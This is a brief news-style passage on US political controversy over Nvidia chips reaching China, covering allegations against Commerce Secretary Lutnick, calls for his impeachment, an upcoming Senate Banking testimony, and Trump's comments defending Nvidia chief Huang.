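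By early December, attention was moving from Huang to Lutnick. CBS News reported allegations that the commerce secretary and a senior official had repeatedly blocked scrutiny of foreign companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Lutnick dismissed the report as "fake news". On 3 December, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, called for his impeachment. Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, and the committee has authorised its chairman to subpoena him if he does not appear.

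Trump continued to defend Huang. He told Fox News on 4 December that he had seen nothing criminal in the Senate testimony, though he said that senators of both parties had been rough on Huang and that "he deserved it perhaps".
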